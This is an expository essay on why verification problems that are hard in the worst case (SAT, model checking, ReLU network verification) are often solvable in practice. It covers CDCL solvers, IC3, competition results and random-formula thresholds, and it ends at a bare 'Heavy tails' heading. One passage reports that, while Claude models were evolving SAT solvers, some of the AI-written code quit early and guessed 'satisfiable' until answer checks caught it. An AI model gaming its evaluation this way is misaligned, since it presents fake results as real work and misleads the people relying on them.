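# Worst-case hardness and practical tractability in verification

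## What worst-case hardness says about a verification problem

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with an automatic tool, that a system has a stated property on every input it may receive. The system may be a digital circuit, a computer program or a trained neural network. The property may be that two circuits compute the same function, that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly.

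Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, places most of these questions among the problems with no known fast general method, and most researchers believe that none exists. Chip designers nonetheless run verification tools every day, some on formulas with a million variables, and the tools usually finish. These facts are compatible because a hardness theorem covers an infinite collection of questions, and engineers have asked only finitely many of them.

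### Witnesses and refutations

Most verification tools look for a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. They turn the system and the negation of the property into constraints whose solutions are counterexamples. In the simplest setting, the constraints form a Boolean formula, and the tool has to solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. The system is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no such assignment exists. A single concrete question, such as whether a particular formula is satisfiable, is called an instance.

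Solvers usually take their formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses, where a clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Three clauses over two variables make a small example:

(x or y), (not x or y), (x or not y)

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three clauses. This assignment is a witness, and it is easy to check. Adding a fourth clause, (not x or not y), makes the formula unsatisfiable, which no single assignment can show. One can prove it by trying all four assignments or by using the resolution rule, which infers (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). The rule is valid because A must be true if x is false, and B must be true if x is true. Here, (x or y) and (not x or y) give y, while (x or not y) and (not x or not y) give not y. Resolving y against not y gives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. These three steps are a refutation,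 a proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

For a formula with n variables, a witness is n bits long and can be checked in one pass over the formula. Showing that no witness exists by trying every combination takes 2^n checks. A resolution refutation may be far shorter, and CDCL, the search method of most modern solvers, in effect looks for one. But nobody knows a proof method that guarantees a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. A bug in a system can therefore be shown with evidence that is quick to check, but a proof that the system is safe may be too long to check quickly.

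### Where verification problems fall

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by its worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the running time t(n) as the maximum number of steps over all inputs of size n. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves with t(n) below a polynomial such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems, such as SAT, in which every "yes" has a short witness that can be checked in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a witness. If "does this system have a bug?" is in NP, then "is this system safe?" is in coNP. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of time. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), in which "for all" and "there exists" may alternate, is true. P lies inside NP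 and coNP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any of these classes differ, so P ≠ NP remains a very widely held conjecture.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation, called a reduction, into it. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP and, by swapping the yes and no answers, for every problem in coNP.

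Checking whether two circuits are equivalent can easily be converted to a SAT problem. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and added gates output 1 whenever their results differ. The circuits are equivalent exactly when no input makes the combined circuit output 1. Deciding whether two circuits differ is NP-complete, and deciding whether they are equivalent is coNP-complete.

Model checking, the verification of systems that change state over time, is harder in theory than SAT. A circuit with n memory bits has up to 2^n states, and the question is whether some sequence of inputs leads from the starting state to a bad one. Finding a path in a graph takes time polynomial in the number of vertices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*), but here 300 memory bits can mean about 2 × 10^90 vertices. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and even the shortest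 path to a bug can be exponentially long. If a tool looks only for bugs within k steps, it can reduce the problem to SAT by chaining together k copies of the circuit. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, relays the complexity theorist Paul Beame's point that the verification community had been attacking PSPACE-hard problems before it turned to SAT, so an NP-complete problem was a step down in difficulty.

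The usual verification question for a neural network is whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given bad set. The most common non-linear unit in verified networks is the ReLU, the function max(0, z). Inputs are real numbers, and one with infinitely many digits cannot serve as a short witness. An early proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is in NP overlooked this. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof by using as the witness a list of which ReLUs are active (positive input) and which are inactive. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and the question becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

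The other half of the proof encodes formulas as networks, and the four clauses above show how. Let the inputs x and y range over the interval from 0 to 1, and write "not x" as 1 − x. The clause (a or b) becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0. Add up the four clause outputs and ask whether the sum can reach 4. On inputs of 0 and 1 it never does, as it should not. But at x = y = 1/2 every clause outputs 1 and the sum is exactly 4, a "solution" that corresponds to no assignment. The reduction therefore needs a device that forces each input to be 0 or 1. The one in Katz and colleagues' original paper did not work (they later corrected it), and Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

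z = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring z = 0 for every input removes the false solutions. The full proof does the same with clauses of three literals, the form of SAT known as 3-SAT, which is already NP-complete.

The problem remains hard even for severely restricted networks. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof for networks only four neurons wide.

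### What the theorem quantifies over

If P ≠ NP, then for every NP-hard verification problem, every algorithm that answers all instances correctly, and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many instances x on which the algorithm takes more than p(|x|) steps, where |x| is the size of x. The theorem states only this, so the slow instances may differ from one algorithm to another.

A stronger form is also true. In 1975 Lynch proved, in *On Reducibility to Complex or Sparse Sets*, that any decidable problem outside P has an infinite set of instances that is hard for every correct algorithm. For any such algorithm and any polynomial, the running time exceeds the polynomial on all but finitely many members of the set, which is now called a complexity core. Her construction lists all programs and gives each an increasing polynomial time limit. It then goes through the inputs in order, strikes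 off any program that returns a wrong answer within its limit, and adds an input to the core when all the surviving programs under consideration exceed their limits on it. Each new member of the core brings one more program under consideration. If the core stopped growing, there would be finitely many survivors under consideration, and on every long enough input at least one would answer within its limit. That answer would be correct, because a wrong one would have struck the program off. Running these survivors in parallel would then solve the problem in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption that it is outside P.

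The phrase "all but finitely many" is necessary because, as Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991) explain in *Instance Complexity*, an algorithm can store the answers to any finite set of instances and look them up. Theorems of this kind therefore imply nothing about a particular chip, or even about all the chips ever made. To measure the difficulty of a single instance, Ko and colleagues use the size of the smallest program that settles it within a time limit and makes no mistakes on other instances, though it may return "don't know" for those. If P ≠ NP, then for an NP-hard problem and any polynomial time limit, this size exceeds any fixed multiple of log |x| for infinitely many instances x. No finite set of special-purpose methods can therefore handle every instance, but this result, too, only places the hard instances somewhere in an infinite set.

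The theorem also does not establish how common hard instances are. If P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems have cores in which the number of instances of length n outgrows every polynomial, but that growth rate still allows these instances to be a tiny fraction of all strings of length n. For example, n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, outgrows every polynomial. At n = 100 it is about 2 × 10^13, while there are about 10^30 binary strings of that length.

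A reduction only partly identifies which instances are hard. If P ≠ NP, some of the networks that encode formulas are hard. Real networks easily meet the structural requirements for NP-hardness, as Sälzer and Lange remark, but this only places them in a class that contains hard members. Classifiers get their weights from training, and the proof gives no reason to think that training produces the weights that encode formulas.

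Hard instances can be found for a given algorithm. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, showed that anyone who has the code of a polynomial-time algorithm that fails to solve SAT can efficiently produce up to three formulas, at least one of which it gets wrong. The method is to write the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which this algorithm cannot find a satisfying assignment" as a formula and run the algorithm on it. If the algorithm returns "unsatisfiable", it is wrong. If it returns "satisfiable", using it to search for the assignment leads either to an inconsistency among its answers or to a formula on which it fails. The result also covers a practical solver with a polynomial time limit if a run that times out is counted as "unsatisfiable". These formulas matter when an adversary chooses the instance, but they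 are tailored to one algorithm and look nothing like a circuit that an engineer would draw.

The size at which the slowness begins is open too, because P ≠ NP is a weak assumption. It is compatible with a SAT algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps, which outgrows every polynomial but has an exponent of only about 4.3 at a million variables. Theorists who want a firmer bound assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, so for some constant ε > 0 the worst formulas take at least about 2^(εn) steps. Nobody knows ε. If it were 0.001, the bound would be 2 for a thousand variables and 2^1000 for a million.

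### How a hardness result can fail to matter

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be tractable in practice, most simply because the instances people meet are not the hard ones. Lipton reports that Ed Clarke, who won a Turing Award for his work on verification, and others told a workshop that their solvers easily handled all the SAT instances that arose naturally in practice. Beame advised treating this claim with caution, since solvers work "except when they fail" and nobody could explain what made them fail. A comparison Lipton offers one of his readers seems to me the right way to think about Clarke's claim. In it, someone has to colour graphs with four colours, an NP-hard problem, and always succeeds. The success is puzzling until somebody notices that all the graphs were planar, meaning that they can be drawn without crossing edges.

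Worst-case cost is the cost on the hardest instance of a given size, so such luck does not affect it. Average-case cost is the cost on an instance drawn at random from a stated distribution. Smoothed cost is the cost on the hardest instance after small random noise is added to it. Both alternatives need a model of where instances come from, and nobody has specified the distribution of industrial circuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worst-case cost is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about the likely inputs.

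A hard problem can also be easy when some parameter k of the instance stays small. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in f(k) · |x|^O(1) steps, so that the running time can grow faster than polynomially only in k. ReLU verification has this property when k is the number of ReLUs, because there are 2^k patterns of active and inactive units and fixing a pattern leaves one linear program. Twenty ReLUs give about a million programs, which is feasible, but a thousand ReLUs give far too many. The running time grows much faster when the parameter is in the exponent of the instance size, as in |x|^k. Froese and colleagues studied whether a layer of m ReLUs with d inputs ever maps two different inputs to the same output. The older method took about m^d steps, and theirs takes about (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. With 5 inputs and 1,000 ReLUs, m^d is 10^15 and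 (d + 1)^d is 7,776. They leave open whether a small input dimension helps as much with verifying a network that has one hidden layer and one output.

Finally, the user may accept "unknown" as an answer. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, decides every instance. If P ≠ NP, no verifier for an NP-hard problem is sound, complete and polynomially fast on all instances, but a tool can have any two of these qualities. Bound propagation, which computes a range for every neuron layer by layer from the allowed inputs, gives up completeness. For example, if two neurons both compute max(0, x) for the same x between 0 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, the output is always 0. Bound propagation in its simplest form tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, so it puts the output between −1 and 1 and cannot confirm that the output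 stays below 1/2.

Better bounds remove this failure, but no polynomial-time method removes them all. If a sound polynomial-time verifier returned "unknown" on only finitely many safe instances, one could store those in a table, treat every other "unknown" as unsafe, and so decide the problem in polynomial time. So if P ≠ NP, every such verifier fails on infinitely many safe systems. A hardware designer who runs into one of them can change the design, an option the theorem does not cover. Lipton credits Suresh Venkatasubramanian with the suggestion that designers routinely rework a circuit until the solver can check it, and that the circuits it cannot check never reach production.

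## How SAT solvers and model checkers solve industrial problems

Nearly all the solvers that settle large industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It grew in the late 1990s out of DPLL, a 1960s search algorithm named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL guesses values for variables one at a time and backtracks when a guess fails. CDCL also works out why the guess failed and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause.

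### A CDCL run on six clauses

Take seven variables, a to g, and these clauses:

1. (not a or b)
2. (not c or d)
3. (not e or f)
4. (not f or g)
5. (not b or not f or not g)
6. (not a or e or f)

The solver starts with a decision, a guess that a is true. Clause 1 now has only one literal (a variable or its negation) that can still satisfy it, so b must be true. Such a forced step is called unit propagation. Nothing else follows yet, so the solver makes a second decision, c true, which forces d to be true by clause 2. A third decision, e true, forces f by clause 3 and then g by clause 4. But clause 5 needs at least one of b, f and g to be false, and all three are true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

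The solver now works backwards. Clause 5 failed because b, f and g are true, and g is true only because of clause 4. Resolving clauses 5 and 4 on g gives the learned clause (not b or not f). The solver stops resolving here because f is the only variable left in the clause that got its value after the latest decision. The learned clause follows from the formula, so adding it removes no solutions.

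Neither c nor d appears in the learned clause, so changing c could not have prevented the conflict. The solver undoes both later decisions and returns to the point where only a and b had values. This is called a backjump. The learned clause now forces f to be false, clause 3 then forces e to be false, and this violates clause 6. Resolving clause 6 with clause 3, the learned clause and clause 1 in turn leaves (not a). So a is false in every solution, and the solver sets it to false permanently. It then decides again that c and e are true, which makes d, f and g true and b false and satisfies all six clauses.

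If the solver reaches a conflict while no decision is in effect, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the resolution steps that produced the learned clauses form a refutation.

The run above had two conflicts. DPLL would have had four with the same decision order, because it would have repeated both conflicts with c false. If twenty unrelated pairs like c and d were decided before e, DPLL would have at least 2^21 conflicts, about two million, and CDCL would still have two.

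### Choosing, forgetting and simplifying

The order of decisions matters a great deal, and solvers choose it by activity. Each variable has a score that rises when the variable takes part in a conflict, and all scores shrink steadily, so recent conflicts count most. The solver decides the unassigned variable with the highest score. After the first conflict above, the scores of b, f and g would rise and c's would not, which keeps the search on the part of the formula that is producing conflicts. Chaff, a solver from 2001, introduced this rule and a faster form of unit propagation, which watches only two literals in each clause and skips the clause until one of them becomes false.

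A long run can produce millions of learned clauses, which fill memory and slow propagation, so solvers regularly delete most of them. When choosing which to keep, the solver Glucose gives priority to clauses whose literals got their values under few different decisions. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) point out in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that Glucose deletes clauses so aggressively that it is no longer guaranteed to finish, though it performs well in practice. Solvers also restart the search periodically while keeping the learned clauses.

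Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search begins. In the example, g occurs only in clauses 4 and 5, so a preprocessor can replace both with their resolvent, (not b or not f), which the search found only after a conflict. Eliminating every variable this way would solve the formula but usually produces far too many clauses, so solvers eliminate a variable only when doing so doesn't make the formula much larger. Preprocessing can help a weak solver considerably. When Fichte and colleagues ran 200 test formulas on a 2019 machine, a plain DPLL solver written by Donald Knuth solved 4 without preprocessing and 45 with it. Knuth's CDCL solver went from 98 to 104.

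### From circuits to formulas

To turn a circuit into clauses, a tool gives every gate its own variable. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes

(not z or x), (not z or y), (z or not x or not y),

which hold together exactly when z equals "x and y". Other simple gates also need only a few clauses, so the formula grows in proportion to the circuit.

Equivalence checking applies this translation to a miter, a circuit that combines two others and outputs 1 when they disagree. A miter's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Iser and Schreiber (2026), in their lecture course *Practical SAT Solving*, compare two miters from the 2023 SAT Competition. The larger, with 260,000 variables and 850,000 clauses, compared circuits that differed, and a solver found a distinguishing input in 1.33 seconds. The smaller, with 4,000 variables and 13,000 clauses, compared equivalent circuits,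 and no sequential solver solved it within 5,000 seconds, although some parallel solvers did. They chose the pair for contrast, but it fits the difference between finding one distinguishing input and proving that none exists.

Industrial equivalence checks are often easier than the second miter because the two circuits have similar internal structure. One may be an optimised version of the other, so many internal signals still agree. SAT sweeping exploits this. The tool feeds random inputs to both circuits and records which pairs of internal signals always have the same value. It then uses small SAT calls to test whether each pair is equal on every input, and merges the pairs that are. Merging signals near the inputs makes later signals easier to compare, so there may be little left to prove by the time the tool reaches the outputs.

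Circuits with memory need a different formula. Bounded model checking asks whether a bad state is reachable within k steps, using k + 1 copies of the memory bits, s0 to sk:

I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and ... and T(s(k−1), sk) and (B(s0) or ... or B(sk))

I holds in starting states, T holds for a pair of states when the circuit can move from the first to the second in one step, and B holds in bad states. A satisfying assignment gives a path from a starting state to a bad state.

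Suppose a counter has 300 memory bits, starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, wrapping around at the end. It can reach 2^299 states. If the only bad state is the number 10, the formula is unsatisfiable up to k = 4 and satisfiable at k = 5, where it contains five copies of a small adder. If the bad state is 2^300 − 2, the shortest path has 2^299 − 1 steps, and no tool can write out the formula. If the bad states are the odd numbers, the counter is safe, but the tool finds the formula unsatisfiable for one k after another and never proves that the counter is safe.

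Bounded model checking is mainly a way to find bugs. Iser and Schreiber date it to about 2000 and credit it with much of the industrial interest in SAT solvers that followed. They also use Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, to show how an encoding can go wrong. The same kind of formula can plan moves in the puzzle, but if the encoder forgets to require that boxes stay put unless pushed, the solver returns a one-step solution in which boxes simply appear on the marked squares. This solution is correct for the formula, just as a proof that a wrongly encoded circuit is safe would be correct for its formula even if the circuit were unsafe.

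### Proofs for any number of steps

Before bounded model checking, the standard method represented whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the memory bits in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. A diagram's size depends on how regular the set is, so a huge set can have a tiny diagram. For example, the diagram for all even 300-bit numbers tests only the lowest bit. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) describes a model checker built on this idea. It finds all reachable states by operating on diagrams instead of listing the states. It starts from the initial set, adds every state reachable in one more step, and repeats until no new states appear.

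On the counter, this forward search would still need 2^299 − 1 rounds, because each round adds only one number. The backward search starts from the odd numbers and adds the states that lead to them. Only odd numbers lead to odd numbers, so it stops after one round and proves the counter safe. The diagrams can also grow too large. The order of the bits can change their size exponentially, and Randal Bryant proved that for the middle bit of a product, every order gives a diagram of exponential size.

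IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011 and which is also known as property directed reachability (PDR), uses SAT calls and avoids both long formulas and diagrams. It looks for an inductive invariant, a property of states that meets three conditions:

- every starting state has it
- a step from a state that has it always leads to another state that has it
- no bad state has it

By induction, a circuit with such an invariant never reaches a bad state. For the counter whose bad states are the odd numbers, the invariant "the lowest bit is 0" is enough. Each of the three conditions concerns at most one step, so checking a proposed invariant takes three SAT calls on small formulas, however long the circuit runs.

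IC3 builds the invariant from clauses. It maintains formulas F0, F1, F2, ..., where Fi holds in every state reachable within i steps. In a four-bit version of the counter, F1 might at first exclude nothing, so a SAT call finds a bad state in it, such as 0101. Another call shows that no starting state leads to 0101 in one step, so IC3 can add a clause that excludes it. Removing states one by one would take too long, so before adding the clause, IC3 drops literals from it as long as SAT calls confirm that the shorter clause is still valid. Here it can drop three of the four literals and keep only "the lowest bit is 0", which excludes all eight odd numbers. If it drops the wrong literals, it needs more rounds. IC3 has its invariant when every step from a state that satisfies some Fi leads to a state that also satisfies Fi. If a bad state traces back to a starting state, the chain of states between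 them is a counterexample.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete, but these methods can determine whether a particular circuit is safe if it has a bug a few steps from the start or a short invariant. Finding such a bug is a SAT problem of modest size. A short invariant is a proof that a few SAT calls can check, although IC3 may still take a long time to find it. Some safe circuits probably have no short invariant. If every safe circuit had one of polynomial size, a circuit would be safe exactly when there exists a short invariant such that, for all states, the three conditions hold. PSPACE-complete problems would then need only one change from "there exists" to "for all", whereas QBF allows any number. Most complexity theorists think such a collapse is as unlikely as P = NP.

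Competition results suggest that the circuits that tools prove safe have manageable invariants. The Hardware Model Checking Competition requires most entrants to supply certificates for their safety proofs. As Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) explain in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, a certificate is a circuit that simulates the original and has an inductive property, and a separate program checks the certificate with SAT solvers. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, found that the certificates were compact and took little computation to verify. This evidence covers only solved circuits. An unsolved one may have no short invariant, or it may have one that the tools failed to find.

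### Measured progress

Faster computers explain part of the solvers' success, and Fichte and colleagues tried to measure how large a part. They ran three old and three new solvers on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per formula. The numbers of formulas solved, out of 200, were:

| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
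| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine, solving 94 formulas against 80. But each group as a whole solved 124, so the two were nearly even. Better solvers or better hardware alone leaves about half of the set unsolved, and the two combined leave almost none. This pattern comes partly from the choice of formulas, because Fichte and colleagues wanted a set that old solvers could partly handle and used Glucose to select it. MapleSat did poorly on the old machine, possibly because its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

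The annual SAT Competition uses harder problems. Its 2025 main track had 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 and the runner-up 321. The best parallel solver, MallobSat, solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds. An "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track counts only if a separate program can check the solver's proof within 45,000 seconds.

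*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, whose solver won the parallel track, reports results from the 2026 SAT Competition. The main-track winner solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds per formula, the best parallel solver solved 300 within 1,000 seconds per formula on 32 cores, and the only qualified entrant in the cloud track solved 301 within 200 seconds per formula on 800 cores. The organisers choose new formulas every year, so the lower main-track count does not mean that solvers became worse. The competition's *Competition Tracks* page allowed for 300 to 600 formulas. The main and parallel winners both used Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula and adds clauses so that the solver does not search equivalent cases repeatedly.

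Model checkers have a similar success rate on their own competition set. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere's *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), the organisers' presentation of the results, lists 330 circuits in the main safety track. Each tool had an hour and 16 processor cores per circuit. The winner, rIC3, which uses the IC3 algorithm, solved 274, finding bugs in 99 and proving 175 safe, and all its certificates passed checking. On circuits that include arrays, a compact way to model memories, the best tool solved only 165 of 310.

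Language models have recently begun to improve solvers too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which two Claude models plan and write changes to an entire solver. It started from five solvers of the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles, testing each version on that year's 400 formulas. The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, against 334 for the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. This lead of 13 is about twice the winner's official lead over the runner-up. But SATLUTION is not listed as a competitor in the official results. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, on machines where AE-Kissat-MAB solved more formulas than its official 327.

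SAT suits having AI systems write solver code because a program can check every answer. In an early trial without fixed rules for the models, 7 of 20 cycles failed, and some of the code stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. Checks on assignments and proofs caught such code. The 2026 competition had separate awards for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned, and barred those solvers from the regular prizes.

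### What the benchmark sets leave out

Success rates in competitions can be higher or lower than in everyday industrial work, because the problems are not a representative sample of that work. In 2025, the hardware competition's organisers began with 20,532 problems, removed 5,412 that every participant had solved within 10 seconds, and then limited how many could come from any one family of similar problems. Engineers' routine problems probably include many that would have been removed, so the tools may well succeed more often in daily use than in the competition.

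Other omissions make the results look too good. The problems are public, and chip companies keep most of their designs private. If designers rework a circuit until the tools can check it, they are unlikely to publish the versions the tools could not check. Very large formulas can also be excluded for practical reasons. In the 2025 SAT Competition, several runs crashed because huge formulas or proofs exhausted the available memory, and Codel and colleagues raised the possibility of limiting formula size in future.

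The benchmark sets also depend on who contributes. One person submitted 8,459 of the 9,306 new safety properties for the 2025 hardware competition, which is partly why the organisers capped each family. Participants supply most SAT Competition formulas, and many have nothing to do with industry. Iser and Schreiber describe a collection of 5,355 formulas in at least 138 families, including hardware verification, sliding puzzles and baseball line-ups. A total such as 327 out of 400 is therefore not a success rate for circuits.

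Some competition problems go unsolved every year. In the 2025 hardware competition, 86 of the 594 problems stated in single bits and 171 of the 640 stated in words and arrays went unsolved by any tool. The SAT organisers deliberately include unsolved problems, and 62 of the 400 formulas in the 2025 set had no known answer when the set was assembled.

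## Random formulas, heavy-tailed run times and solver portfolios

Competition results show which formulas today's solvers fail to solve, but those formulas differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes them difficult. Random formulas are easier to study because a few numbers specify how they are generated.

The standard model for random formulas is random 3-SAT, in which a formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability 1/2. Any given assignment violates such a clause with probability 1/8, so a formula has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments. With 100 variables, this average is about 5 × 10^12 for 300 clauses and 0.00002 for 600. The ratio m/n, known as the clause density, therefore largely determines whether a random formula has a solution. It also has a large effect on how long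 solvers take.

### Where the hard random formulas are

Goldberg's 1979 analysis implied that DPLL, the ancestor of CDCL, takes only polynomial time on average on random formulas in which each literal appears in each clause with a fixed probability. A few years later, Franco and Paull showed that this result reflected the choice of distribution rather than the strength of DPLL, because a fixed number of random guesses almost always finds a satisfying assignment for such formulas (recounted in Cook and Mitchell, 1997, *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*).

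In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor looked for the region where hard instances are common. Their clearest case was graph colouring, which other researchers had found "almost always easy" on random graphs. They first simplified each graph with rules that need no search, such as deleting any node with fewer neighbours than there are colours. On the graphs that remained, the amount of search peaked sharply at a particular average number of neighbours, about 5.4 for three colours. The chance that a colouring exists fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at the same point. They saw similar peaks for two routing problems on graphs. They had less evidence on SAT, because the only hard formulas they could make were translations of colouring problems.

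Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, generated hard formulas directly by using clauses of fixed length. As Cook and Mitchell describe the experiments, DPLL solved most random 3-SAT formulas very quickly at densities below 3. Formulas were moderately harder at densities above 6 and dramatically harder in between. Difficulty peaked near the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable, which later experiments with larger formulas put at about 4.27. Another group found the same easy-hard-easy pattern with a substantially different algorithm. With longer clauses, the peak occurs at higher densities and the formulas there are much harder.

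The usual explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, so a search soon finds one. With many clauses, the solver reaches a contradiction after a few decisions and can discard the partial assignment. Near the peak, there are few or no solutions but many assignments that violate only a few clauses, and the solver often has to set many variables before it can rule out a branch.

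### What is proved and what physicists predict

Researchers long conjectured that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes a sudden jump as n grows. Under this conjecture, each clause length k has a constant α(k), called the satisfiability threshold. The probability that a formula is satisfiable tends to 1 at any fixed density below α(k) and to 0 at any fixed density above it.

The average number of solutions, 2^n × (7/8)^m, gives an upper bound on the threshold. This average shrinks towards zero as formulas grow if m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19, so almost all large formulas above that density are unsatisfiable. But the average is a poor guide to the true threshold, because formulas with very many solutions pull it up. At density 4.27, a formula with 100 variables has about 200,000 solutions on average, although roughly half of these formulas have none.

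Friedgut proved in 1999 that for every k the change happens in a window whose width shrinks to zero. His theorem does not give the window's position, which could move as n grows. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k*, proved the full conjecture for all k above some constant and gave an explicit formula for the threshold. The threshold is close to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, or about 709 clauses per variable for k = 10. Their theorem does not settle k = 3, so the value 4.27 rests on experiments and calculations from physics.

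The formula that Ding and colleagues confirmed came from statistical physicists, who treat a random formula like a disordered material. The physicists also predict that above a certain density, still below the satisfiability threshold, the solutions break up into clusters, which are groups of similar assignments, with each group far from the others. They describe the clusters with a function Σ(s), where about e^(Σ(s)n) clusters contain about e^(sn) solutions each. With n = 1,000, Σ = 0.01 means about 22,000 clusters of that size, and Σ = −0.01 means typically none. Σ falls as density rises. At the condensation threshold, the solutions go from being spread over exponentially many clusters to being concentrated in a handful of large ones. At the satisfiability threshold, Σ becomes negative for every s and the last clusters disappear.

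Ding and colleagues call this derivation highly non-rigorous, but they proved that it gives the correct threshold for large k. Other mathematicians have proved parts of the clustering picture.

Neither a sharp threshold nor clustering makes a problem hard by itself. Random 2-SAT has a proven threshold at density 1, yet a linear-time algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula. Cheeseman and colleagues had found no phase boundary for 2-SAT, and they suggested that phase transitions might help to distinguish NP-complete problems from those in P. Systems of random exclusive-or equations also have a sharp threshold, and their solutions form clusters below it, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. Clusters hinder methods that move from one assignment to a similar one, which elimination does not do.

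### Finding a solution and proving there is none

At the peak, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are hard for different reasons. A satisfiable formula has a short witness, which a solver could find at once by lucky guesses, so the difficulty is in the search. For large k, there is a wide range of densities at which solutions almost certainly exist but, as of 2014, no efficient algorithm was proven to find them. The best such algorithm worked up to a density of order 2^k (ln k)/k, which is a shrinking fraction of the threshold of about 2^k ln 2 as k grows.

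Luck helps much less on an unsatisfiable formula, because there is no satisfying assignment to find. A CDCL solver has to construct a resolution refutation, and at any fixed density above the threshold, even the shortest refutation is almost always exponentially long in n. Adding clauses shortens refutations, which is why difficulty falls beyond the peak.

Different methods work best on satisfiable and unsatisfiable random formulas. Local search starts from a random complete assignment and repairs it. One version, WalkSAT, repeatedly picks a violated clause at random and changes the value of one of its variables, chosen either at random or to leave the most clauses satisfied. Such methods can find solutions that a systematic search would take far too long to reach, but they cannot prove that no solution exists. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) reports that in the random category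 of the 2007 SAT Competition, local search solvers took the top places for satisfiable formulas, while all the medals for unsatisfiable formulas went to solvers that include systematic search.

### Density and industrial formulas

Clause density is a useful guide to random formulas because everything else about them is random. In a formula that encodes a circuit, the arrangement of the clauses matters most, and the density can be almost the same whatever the circuit computes. The usual translation gives a two-input AND gate one new variable and three clauses, so a circuit made of AND gates and inverters has a density of about 3 whether it adds or multiplies.

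Iser and Schreiber compared two equivalence checks that both have a density of about 3.3. A solver settled the larger one almost at once, but no sequential solver settled the smaller one within the time limit. The smaller formula is also unsatisfiable, although nearly all large random 3-SAT formulas at that density are satisfiable.

In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) fitted a statistical model to predict the logarithm of a solver's run time from the number of variables, the number of clauses, their ratio (the density), and products of these. The model explained 3% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.03) on 1,237 formulas from the application tracks of past competitions, but 84% on 4,968 formulas from SAGE, a tool that generates test inputs for programs. The results probably differ because the SAGE formulas all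 come from one program and resemble one another, so a bigger one is usually harder. The application formulas come from many sources, and those with the same size and density can have very different run times.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), reviewing proposed explanations in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, likewise describe the hardness of industrial formulas as largely uncorrelated with density.

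### Heavy tails

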